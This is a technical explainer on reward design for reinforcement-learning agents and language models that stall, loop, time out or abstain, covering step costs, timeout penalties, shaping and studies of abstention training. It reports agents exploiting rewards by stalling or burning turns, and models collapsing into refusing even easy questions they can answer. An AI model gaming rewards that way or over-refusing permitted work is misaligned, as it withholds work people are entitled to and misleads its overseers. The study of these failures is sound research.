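With P = 3, setting off returns −1.7 on the steepest grade and +0.9 on the next, so a stalling robot should wait only on the steepest. With P = 20, it should also wait on the middle grade, where setting off now returns −5. Robot A's timeouts follow these predictions closely, while robot B's hardly change. With 1,000 episodes, sampling error on a figure near 40% is about 1.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. (Training runs can differ by more than that, so a real audit should repeat each one with several random seeds.)

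Robot A is stalling. It still waits at γ = 1, so it is escaping the penalty, not just postponing it. Robot B has the same incentive but waits for another reason. The designer sees it rolling back and forth at the edge of the steep ramps, where the slope hides a marker it steers by. When the designer moves the marker, the robot goes down the ramp. If the designer had tested only the step cost, both robots would have seemed to be stalling.

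### Language-model agents that loop or wait

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many language models that repeat themselves or use up their turns. For these models, the tests above mostly point to causes other than a penalty.

Finding more timeouts on hard questions is weak evidence of stalling. Stalling before a penalty would produce that pattern, but so can looping that was not learned to avoid a penalty. Pipis and colleagues measured looping on AIME problems. OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most likely next token. Its teacher, the larger model whose output it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. Imitating a teacher involves no penalty for a wrong answer, so the smaller model could not have learned to loop to avoid one. Yet it looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

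They propose that such a model loops when the next useful step is hard to learn and an easy repetition is available. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the useful step from two others that look equally suitable, it splits the 70% among the three, giving each about 23%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, and the student may keep making it. Choosing tokens more randomly mostly removed the loops. A designer should therefore count loops at the randomness used in training. Loops that appear only with less randomness were rare in training, so the reward can hardly have reinforced them.

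Chen and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model repeated a call in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the system summarised older steps to save space. When they deleted the record of the model's latest call at 300 points in these runs, it made the same call again 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. The rewards were the same in both conditions, so a designer who sees an agent repeat itself should try restoring its full history before changing the reward.

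Training the model to prefer the first useful action it had taken after a loop reduced its steps per task from 15.00 to 4.67. Its success rate went from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of its earlier steps had therefore neither gathered useful information nor improved its chances of success.

Sometimes an agent repeats a failed call because the call is still in its record. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call had failed. With the failed call and its error message in view, the models gave a probability of 0.54 to making the same call again, out of four candidates, up from 0.06 before the failure. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed most of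 the effect, but telling the models not to repeat the call did not help.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose model repeated itself less when it could see its last call. But their model was larger and most of its calls had returned a normal result, while Gumaan looked only at failed calls. A designer may need to test both removing the text of failed calls and restoring the rest of the history.

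*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that often used up its budget on a mechanical puzzle by repeating short sequences of actions. Randomly corrupting some of its observations made these sequences about 26% less likely at the best noise level. The noise did not make finishing more rewarding, so the agent was probably stuck in a pattern that depended on seeing the same thing each time.

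An agent that is neither looping nor waiting can also run for a long time because it is following a mistaken plan. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by agents built on seven leading models. Failures usually began within the first few steps, mostly because the agent was wrong about something, and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. To recognise such a run, the designer can find the first error and check whether the later steps would make sense if the agent's mistaken belief were true.

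Before testing for stalling, it helps to check whether running out of turns would benefit the agent. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) describes a search agent that scores −1 if it passes its turn limit without answering, a lower score than it gets for a wrong answer. If that agent ran out of turns, it would not be to escape a worse score.

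*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes a stronger possible case of stalling. It masks attempts that run out of turns or tokens, so an unfinished attempt can be better than a wrong answer. In early versions, the system answered a malformed tool call with an error message and let the model continue. After about 40 training updates, smaller models often collapsed into making many malformed calls. These calls could have been a way to use up turns, but Gumaan's results suggest that the models may have been copying failed calls from their own history. Retraining with unfinished attempts scored as wrong would test the first explanation, and removing the text of the failed calls would test the second.

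## Charging for time: step costs, idle timers and timeout penalties

If an agent stalls, like robot A in the audit, the designer can add a time penalty so that waiting reduces the agent's return. This penalty can apply at every step, only during idle time, or once at the time limit, and its size matters as much as its form.

### Sizing a step cost

A step cost prevents stalling if it exceeds the threshold in every state where the agent would otherwise wait but the designer wants it to act. In the standard example at γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.04 without a time limit, but 0.22 if the robot has 20 steps left and the value after the time limit is treated as zero.

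The size of the step cost also determines which risks the robot takes. Without a time limit, the robot acts whenever X is above −c/(1−γ). At c = 0.05 this threshold is −5, so the robot tries every ramp on which it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At c = 0.1 the threshold is −10, and the robot tries every ramp on which it has any chance of success. The step cost doesn't make the robot drive better, so it now drops seven crates in ten on the standard ramp. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where the robot needs practice, but not in a warehouse.

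The step cost also applies while the robot is working, which can make it rush. Suppose a more skilled robot can drive down carefully in 50 steps, with a 90% chance of success, or quickly in 5 steps, with a 70% chance. With no step cost, the careful descent returns 4.84 and the quick one 3.80. Above a step cost of about 0.03, the quick descent returns more. A beginner needs a step cost above 0.04 to start moving, and that is high enough to make the skilled robot choose the quick descent. The skilled robot needs no step cost, so the designer can lower it as the driving improves.

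Lowering a step cost later in training may not undo a habit of hurrying. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained simulated pedestrians to get past a moving car that blocked their way. One group was first rewarded for approaching the goal and penalized only for walking too fast. These pedestrians tried to pass in front of the car before it hit them, and they did not learn to walk efficiently when the researchers switched them to a reward for saving energy. Pedestrians trained on the energy reward from the start waited for the car or walked behind it. The first group's reward contained no step cost, so this is evidence only about how long a hurried habit lasts.

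### Ending the episode on purpose

On a long task, the step costs along the way can add up to more than the penalty for failing. Without discounting, an agent that is n steps from certain success does better by failing at once when

nc > R + P

With R = P = 10 and c = 0.22, the cost that covers the last 20 steps, a robot does better to drop the crate immediately than to deliver it if it is at least 91 steps from delivery without discounting, or at least 98 steps at γ = 0.99. A robot that starts a 100-step episode 98 steps from delivery should therefore drop the crate immediately. At γ = 0.99, future step costs total at most 100c, so the problem cannot arise while c is below 0.1.

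*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example in which an agent can reach its goal in two moves or an unsafe state in one. Every move has a reward of −1, and both states end the episode. If the unsafe state carries no extra penalty, going there loses 1 and reaching the goal loses 2, so the best policy is to go to the unsafe state. Reaching the goal becomes the better choice only when entering the unsafe state loses more than 2 in total.

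They also trained agents on a small grid with lava next to the starting square. Each step gave a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gave +1, and a quarter of the time a random action replaced the agent's choice. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. Agents trained with small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early, while agents trained with large penalties took longer to learn.

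For tasks without discounting or randomness, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the penalty must exceed the range of the rewards multiplied by D, the largest number of steps that a policy guaranteed to finish can take. In the two-move example, the range is 1 and D is 2, so the penalty must exceed 2. If outcomes are partly random, the formula divides this product by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending, so the penalty must be larger when the agent has less control.

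Raising the penalty for failure brings back stalling. With P = 20, the robot 98 steps from delivery no longer gains by dropping the crate. But on the standard ramp with 20 steps left, the step cost needed to make it act rises from 0.22 to 0.60. The proof avoids this conflict by assuming that never finishing gives a return of negative infinity. A positive step cost guarantees this only when there is no discounting and no time limit.

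*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a more general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. If every reward is negative and the end of the agent's existence counts as zero, the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence immediately. If the rewards run from 0 to 1 instead, ending is the worst outcome. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step can therefore change what the agent does when it can choose how long an episode lasts.

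Negative rewards can also appear by accident when software learns the reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a common formula, the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. An agent trained on it tends to end the episode as soon as it can.

A designer can check training code for such a bias with a test from *DERAIL* (2020). The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. A sound algorithm learns to keep going in the first version and to stop at once in the second. An algorithm that stops early in both, or keeps going in both, has a bias that doesn't come from the task's rewards.

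### Charging only for inaction

An idle timer penalises the agent after a set time without action and then restarts, so normal work incurs no penalty. Suppose the robot loses K after every ten idle steps. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worse than acting at once if K is above about 0.42. But the first nine idle steps carry no penalty, and waiting through them improves the return from −4 to −3.65, so the robot should still wait nine steps before it sets off.

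Multiplayer Atari games use timers of this kind. *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) extended the Atari collection to games with several learning players. In Double Dunk, Othello, Tennis and Video Checkers, one player could hold up the game indefinitely by not acting, so the paper changed the rewards to make a player who stalls for several hundred frames lose the game. It did not compare training with and without this rule, so the rule's effect on the agents is unknown.

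The current rule for Tennis is milder. According to the Farama Foundation's *Tennis* page, a player who doesn't serve within three seconds of receiving the ball gets −1, the same as for losing a point, and the timer restarts. A weak player that would lose a match by 24 points would lose more by holding the ball for longer than 72 seconds. If it discounts future rewards, it can still gain a little by serving at the last moment each time.

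The opponent gets nothing when the timer runs out, so the game is no longer purely zero-sum, with one player's loss always the other's gain. This matters if the training method relies on the game being zero-sum. Giving the opponent +1 would fix this, but it would also reward the opponent for a lapse it did nothing to cause.

A game that needs a timer is easy to overlook. Black and colleagues changed four games, but Pong was not one of them. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* record that its developers added a timer to the Pong games in June 2021 because a player could previously stall for ever without a penalty.

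An agent may be able to avoid a timeout penalty with pointless movement, depending on what resets the timer. In the rules on the Farama Foundation's *Othello* and *Video Checkers* pages, a player has ten seconds to take a turn, so moving the cursor around the board is not enough. The condition on the foundation's *Double Dunk* page is looser. In the stage where players choose a strategy, a player gets −1 if it "does not select any action" for two seconds. Choosing a strategy means holding one button for a few steps and then letting go. If any button press resets the timer, an agent could keep pressing buttons without completing a choice. A designer who uses the game can check the code to see whether this is possible.

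Rewards for movement have produced pointless movement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe an earlier reward that favoured a normal walking speed in any direction. The simulated pedestrians lengthened their routes to keep up that speed instead of slowing down. An idle timer can also penalise good play. Black and colleagues trained a Tennis agent that moved quickly to the best spot for receiving a basic serve and stayed there, which worked well against a random opponent.

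For the warehouse robot, a timer that resets whenever the wheels turn would reward rolling back and forth. The designer could reset it only when the robot gets ten centimetres closer to its goal than its previous closest point. On a five-metre approach to the ramp, that allows at most 50 resets. The robot can still delay by creeping forward between resets, but at the top of the ramp it has to go down or start incurring the idle penalty.

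### A penalty for running out of time

The designer can also charge a single penalty L when the time limit arrives and the task is unfinished. With no step cost, an agent that never acts gets a return of −γᵀL. This is worse than acting at once when

L > |X|/γᵀ

In the standard example with a limit of 100 steps, that means L must be above 4/0.366, or about 10.9.

Such a penalty does not make the robot act at once. If the robot can see the clock, it does better by waiting 99 steps and going down on the last one, for a return of −1.48. The table gives the penalty needed and the return from this last-moment attempt.

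| Steps left | L that makes never acting worse than acting at once | Return from acting on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | −3.65 |
| 50 | 6.6 | −2.44 |
| 100 | 10.9 | −1.48 |
| 200 | 29.9 | −0.54 |
| 500 | 609 | −0.03 |

On the last step, the robot compares an immediate −4 with a penalty of L one step later, so any L above about 4.04 makes it go. A larger L doesn't make it go sooner. The agents in the labour games also left their work until the deadline.

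A robot that cannot see the clock cannot time its attempt, but it still gains by delaying. With L = 10.9, its best policy is to set off with a fixed probability of about 2% on each step. This policy's return is about −3.1, and the robot runs out of time in roughly one episode in seven.

The timeout penalty works much better together with a step cost. If m steps remain, waiting them out returns

−(1−γᵐ)·c/(1−γ) − γᵐ·L

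The return from stalling until time runs out is a weighted average of −c/(1−γ) and −L, where c is the step cost, γ is the discount factor and L is the timeout penalty. If both values are below X, the return from acting at once, then acting at once is better however much time is left. In the standard example, c = 0.05 and L = 5 are enough. Without a timeout penalty, the step cost would have to be above 4 to make acting better on the last step.

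A smaller step cost also gives the robot less reason to fail on purpose. Knox and colleagues recommend testing a reward function by comparing the returns of runs that a person can easily rank. The table applies this test to a robot that is 98 steps from a guaranteed delivery in a 100-step episode.

| Charges | Deliver the crate | Wait until time runs out | Drop the crate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
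| c = 0.22, no timeout penalty | −10.05 | −13.95 | −10 |
| c = 0.05, L = 5 | +0.60 | −5.00 | −10 |

The first set of charges ranks dropping the crate highest. The second ranks delivery highest and dropping it lowest.

L should also stay below the penalty for any failure that the agent can bring about itself. If L is 15 and P is 10, a robot with no chance of success does best to drop the crate just before the limit. The penalties for the self-driving system in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) may create this incentive. An episode ends with −10 if the car takes too long to make progress, while a collision has a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. A car that cannot get past an obstacle would lose 10 by waiting for the timeout but only 3 by hitting the obstacle at 2 metres per second. Discounting or the other rewards could make waiting the better choice, and this arithmetic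 does not show that the trained car learned to hit obstacles.

### Timeout penalties in the crowd experiments

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a timeout penalty that depends on how much of the task remains. They first trained simulated pedestrians to reach their goals, then switched the reward to minimising energy use, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Without a timeout penalty, the pedestrians soon stood still for the whole episode, even though they had learned to reach their goals, and even when they still got a reward for doing so.

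The penalty was an estimate of the energy a pedestrian would need to finish the journey. One version assumed the most efficient walking speed. The other used the pedestrian's own average speed towards the goal so far, with a minimum of 0.1 metres a second. In the basic energy model, the penalty for each remaining metre is about 3.4 joules per kilogram at the efficient speed and 22.4 at the minimum speed.

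When the penalty was based on the pedestrians' own speed, they kept some of their ability but reached the goal significantly less often than in the main set-up, which also rewarded progress towards it. When the penalty was based on efficient speed, they approached the goal slowly and incurred the low penalty at the end.

The lower penalty was too weak because a pedestrian ten metres from its goal would lose almost the same amount by standing still as by walking there. After discounting, walking directly to the goal loses about 23.6, while standing still for 200 steps loses 19.3 in energy. Discounting over those 200 steps shrinks the lower penalty from 33.5 to 4.5, so standing still loses 23.8 in total. With the higher penalty, it loses 49.3.

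When the researchers instead set γ to 1 throughout training, the pedestrians performed as well as in the main set-up with no timeout penalty. A ten-metre walk takes 7.5 seconds, so the 20-second limit was long enough to make walking worthwhile without discounting.

### Penalties that offset discounting

A designer who wants to keep γ below 1 can make the penalty for failure grow by a factor of 1/γ on every step, which cancels its discounting. In the standard example, acting after k steps then returns

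3γᵏ − 7

The expected return is −4 if the robot acts immediately and −5.89 if it waits 99 steps. Delay lowers the return because the reward for success shrinks while the penalty does not. The robot can avoid the penalty by never acting, so this design also needs a timeout penalty, L. If L is just above 10.9, a robot with 100 steps left goes at once, whereas with a fixed failure penalty it would wait for the last step. L must be above 16.1 to make a robot that reaches the ramp at the last moment go rather than time out.

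The failure penalty passes 27 after 100 steps and 1,500 after 500, and the robot can predict it only if it can see the clock. The penalty also grows when the robot has a good reason for reaching the ramp late. After 69 steps it has doubled, so going down is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least two in three. A step cost of 0.05 removes the gain from postponing with much smaller penalties.

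The same growth factor appears in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), which deals with a different fault, failures that become unavoidable before they happen. For example, a car may already be going too fast to avoid a collision that is still some steps away. Discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps, so the agent may accept it in exchange for the reward from driving fast.

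They assume that the failure follows within H steps of the action that makes it unavoidable, and that the agent then gets −C on every later step. At best, a doomed action earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and −C for ever after. At worst, a safe action earns the lowest possible reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

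If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, C must be above 0.11 when H is 10 and above 1.73 when H is 100. If the episode ends at the failure with a single penalty, that penalty must be above these values divided by 1−γ, or about 10.6 and 173.

Meeting this bound does nothing to prevent stalling. The proof compares a doomed action with the worst safe future, which could be standing still forever. It also assumes nothing is random, so an agent in a safe place always has an action that keeps it safe. But every attempt on the ramp carries some risk, so a larger penalty makes waiting more attractive.

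Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes in an appendix, but their formula never yields a usable penalty. It would do so only if a dangerous action's minimum chance of early failure, reduced by discounting, exceeded the level of risk that counts as safe. They also note that this chance cannot exceed that level even before discounting.

Their experiments used four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Failure meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The method learned a model of each robot, looked ten steps ahead, and updated C from the rewards observed. Its returns were similar to or higher than those of four other safety methods, with a fraction of the failures. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning. Because the robots earned a steady reward for moving,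 the experiments could not show whether a large C makes an agent stall when it has little to gain.

In a later study, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had the agent estimate the penalty during training, as the gap between the highest and lowest values it had predicted so far. In a navigation task with hazards, this agent had far fewer collisions than agents trained with three standard methods, but it earned lower returns. The researchers attribute this to detours around hazards, which reduce the reward for moving towards the goal.

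Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, reused the bound from Thomas and colleagues in a method that needs no model of the environment. On seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer safety violations than six others, with competitive or higher returns. It also rescales the ordinary rewards according to the estimated risk of failure, so these results do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

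That rescaling could undo a step cost. The method multiplies every negative reward by the estimated risk and a tuning factor. If the robot's estimated risk at the top of the ramp is 1% and the factor is 1, a step cost of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0005, far below the 0.04 needed to make the robot act. Adding the step cost after the rescaling would avoid this.

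## Changing the objective or offering a way to stop

A designer who does not want to penalize the agent for taking time can change how it weighs early and late rewards, or give it a better option than waiting. Changing the weighting mainly affects agents that postpone a penalty. An agent that waits to escape the penalty entirely usually needs a better option.

### Raising the discount factor

A higher γ lowers the step cost needed to make the robot act. In the standard case, a step cost of 0.01 is enough once γ exceeds 1 − c/|X|, or 0.9975.

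Learning then becomes noisier and slower. In a long task where the reward on each step varies independently with a variance of 1, the return has a variance of 1/(1−γ²). This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, so a learner that averages returns needs ten times as much data for the same precision. Bootstrapping also slows down, because a round of updates over all situations may shrink the largest error only to γ times its previous size. Halving the error can therefore take 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

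A lower γ also helps when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a particular term to the loss. If a designer raised γ and added that term to keep the benefit, the learner would therefore reach the same estimates as before, with late penalties still shrunk. Another regulariser might help, but Amit et al. found that the benefit depends strongly on the data, including its quantity.

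Some of the trouble at γ = 1 comes from hidden time limits. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent given the time remaining learned accurately how its expected return declines towards the end of an episode, while an agent without that information learned a constant estimate. Telling the agent how much time remains may therefore make a high γ easier to use, but a high γ does not remove the incentive to escape.

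### Average reward and finer criteria

For tasks that never end, a designer can drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step, called the *gain*. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* that designers commonly approximate the gain by using a γ close to 1.

Suppose the robot faces the ramp once and then rests for ever with no further reward. Over N steps, going down averages −4/N per step, which approaches zero as N grows, so the gain is zero whether the robot goes now, in a hundred steps or never. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.01, never going has a gain of −0.01 and is worse than going, but going after a million steps still has the same gain as going now.

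Delay does matter if crates keep arriving. If each attempt takes 50 steps and has a total reward of −4, going down every time without waiting averages −0.08 per step. Waiting 100 steps before each attempt raises the average to −0.027, and waiting forever with no penalty raises it to zero. Stalling therefore gives a higher average reward unless each step of waiting is penalised by more than 0.08.

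To separate policies with the same gain, theorists use the *bias*, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and the gain. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that two such policies may collect different rewards before they settle into their long-run behaviour. With a step cost of 0.01, going down the single ramp now has a bias of −4 and going after a hundred steps has a bias of −5, so the robot should go now. If waiting is free, never going has a gain and a bias of zero, so it is better than going at any time.

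Policies can also tie on bias. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes a sequence of further criteria. Each repeats the bias calculation, using the negative of the previous bias as the reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best on every criterion in the sequence, and every finite task has at least one such policy. It is also optimal under ordinary discounting for every γ close enough to 1.

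This refinement can make postponing optimal again. Suppose the robot must go down within the next hundred steps and waiting carries no penalty. Every choice of time then has a gain of zero and a bias of −4. The next criterion adds 4 for each step before the loss, so the latest time scores highest. Any positive step penalty prevents this, because going now then has the highest bias. With a step penalty of 0.01, the Blackwell-optimal choice is also optimal under ordinary discounting for every γ above 0.9975.

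Dewanto and Gallagher developed an algorithm that optimises the gain first and then the bias. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) outlines another, which solves a second average-reward problem to choose among policies with the best gain. In an episodic task, setting γ to 1 and adding a small penalty for each step produces the same ordering with standard tools.

### Why shaping leaves the incentive in place

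A designer might instead try to coax the robot down the ramp with extra rewards for progress. Potential-based shaping does this by giving each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adding

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives their converse, that no other kind of bonus for moving between situations is sure to preserve the optimal policies in every task, apart from a rescaling of the rewards. If stalling is optimal, the guarantee protects it.

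Suppose the top of the ramp has a potential of 10, equal to the penalty P, and the potential is zero once the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, each step of waiting then reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary step penalty of that size would be more than enough to get the standard robot moving. But acting ends the episode, which takes the potential from 10 to zero and reduces the reward by an extra 10.

| Choice | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
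|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | 0 | −10 |
| Act with a 30% chance of success | −4 | −14 |
| Act when failure is certain | −10 | −20 |

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the general reason, which is that shaping subtracts a situation's potential from the value of every action available there, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. With a potential of −10, the robot would get 10 for acting and 0.1 for every idle step. The shaping would not cause the stalling, though the rewards for idling might make it look that way in the logs.

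Shaping can still help a robot that is slow because it lacks skill. For simple learners that store a separate value for each action, shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. It can therefore lead the robot to try an unexplored ramp that is worth descending.

The guarantee can fail where an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), Grześ showed in 2017 that the optimal policy can change if episodes end in states with non-zero potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent can influence where it ends up. It can therefore influence how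 much potential is left over.

With a limit of 100 steps and a cut-off worth zero, a robot that waits throughout keeps 36.6% of the potential of 10. Waiting therefore returns −6.34 instead of −10, while acting still returns −14, so the advantage of stalling grows from 4 to 7.66. A negative potential shrinks that advantage. The leftover from a potential of −L has the same effect as a timeout penalty of L, so a potential below about −10.9 makes acting at once better than never acting.

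Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, including one that runs out of time. This works when the cut-off counts as a true end. If the code bootstraps at the cut-off, it should keep the ordinary potential, because the learner's estimate for the last situation already has that potential subtracted from it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves the final potentials in place to speed up learning, even though this may change the optimal policy. A designer who does this should check again what returns stalling earns.

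### A reward for stopping

An agent may wait because its only other choice is an attempt that will probably fail. The designer can add an action that ends the episode, reports that the task is not done and gives a fixed reward u. For the warehouse robot, this action could be calling a person to move the crate.

With u = 0 and a step cost of 0.01, the robot gets 0 by stopping at once, −1 by waiting forever and −4 by going down. It should stop at once, whatever the discount factor or time limit. Without a step cost, waiting forever and stopping both give 0 when u = 0, so u should be slightly positive to make stopping better.

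If u is negative, stopping carries a penalty that the agent can postpone by waiting. At u = −1 and γ = 0.99, the robot does better by waiting than by stopping unless the step cost exceeds 0.01, compared with the 0.04 needed without the option to stop. If u is large and positive, the robot stops too often. At u = 2, it stops on every ramp where its chance of success is below 60%, although going down breaks even at 50%. A robot that always stops also gets no more practice at going down ramps than one that always waits.

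For a language model, the option to stop is usually an answer such as "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The model should therefore abstain when p is below one half. If a wrong answer scores −λ instead, the threshold becomes λ/(1+λ), which is about 91% at λ = 10.

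Running out of budget must score less than abstaining, but masking the attempts that run out can undo this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and that out of eight attempts, four are right, one is wrong, one abstains and two run out. If the code leaves the two masked attempts out of the mean, the other six average 0.5. The abstention then has a negative advantage, so training discourages abstaining but not running out. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) avoids the problem by assigning a reward of −0.5λ to any response that exceeds the token limit.

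Signs that an attempt is going badly may appear only partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the chance of success from a model's internal activations, and stopped an attempt when this estimate fell below the reward for abstaining. Without early stopping, one model answered 16% of olympiad problems correctly. When the rule stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

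Wrong answers scored 0 in that work, so the model had no penalty to avoid, and the rule operated on an already trained model. Using the rule during training would give a model a way to stop when it might otherwise start to use up its budget.

### Models trained with three scores

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on factual questions, scoring right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. With retrieved documents, the larger model got 56.6% of the questions right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. When they scored abstentions as wrong, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Scoring abstentions at 0 therefore lowered the share of right answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 20.

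They also varied the reward for abstaining. The table includes the chance of success above which answering pays.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the lost answers were right. That share lies between the two thresholds, as expected if the model judges its own chances well. Going from −0.5 to 0 removed far fewer right answers than the thresholds predict, so the results only partly fit this expectation.

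The model rarely abstained on school mathematics problems, which were easier and not part of its training. It abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model that had learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times. That model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and got 2.4% right. Its training included no penalty, so overcautious abstention can come from the examples as well as from the reward.

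Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that the same reward can have very different effects on different models. On medical multiple-choice questions with a reward of 0 for abstaining, a 2-billion-parameter model abstained 78% of the time and a 4-billion-parameter model 16%. At +0.3, the figures were 100% and 41%. The smaller model had started with 46.8% of its answers right, so an average answer lost points. If it could not tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best policy was to abstain on everything. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.)

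A model can also fail to discover the option to abstain because it abstains too rarely for training to reinforce it. On open-ended mathematics, the smaller model abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and never abstained after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. After imitation training on examples of abstaining, it abstained often, but with a reward of 0 for abstaining, it did so on 96.1% of the problems and got only 1.9% right.

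Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training but only 10% by step 300, so stopping the run early would have left a model that almost always abstained.

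The λ = 1 model could solve many of the puzzles it abandoned. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The first abstention may still have been sensible, because that attempt might have been stuck even if a fresh one would succeed. Where a retry takes little time or compute, a designer can recover some of the lost answers this way.

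### When a model stops answering altogether

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict that training pushes a model towards abstaining when the penalty λ exceeds p/(1−p), where p is the model's accuracy before training. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 70.1% of school mathematics problems correctly, so the predicted threshold was about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, probably because it improved during training. At about four times the predicted threshold, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had always solved, which it would have kept answering if it had decided on each problem separately.

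Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, traced how this happens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points on average. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

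When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal for only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the pressure to refuse came from the hard questions. Training on hard questions makes the model more likely to refuse them and, because it uses the same parameters for every question, more likely to refuse easy ones too. Once nearly every attempt is a refusal, training has hardly any right answers to reinforce, and the usual penalty for departing from the original model also fades. As refusals increase, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

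In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, barely answered for about 6,000 updates, and then recovered on most of the easy questions. Few designers would train that long without seeing improvement.

Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse because retrieved documents made answering worthwhile on average. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller model in *TruthRL* still answered about a third of the questions after training without documents, though it had begun with 30.6% of its answers right and 48.1% wrong. Che and colleagues also made their model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they did not test refusals that can come anywhere in a response.

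GRPO can distort the penalty as well. If seven attempts in a group of eight abstain and the eighth answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. In such a group, a penalty of 9, which should make the model answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation keep the intended penalty.

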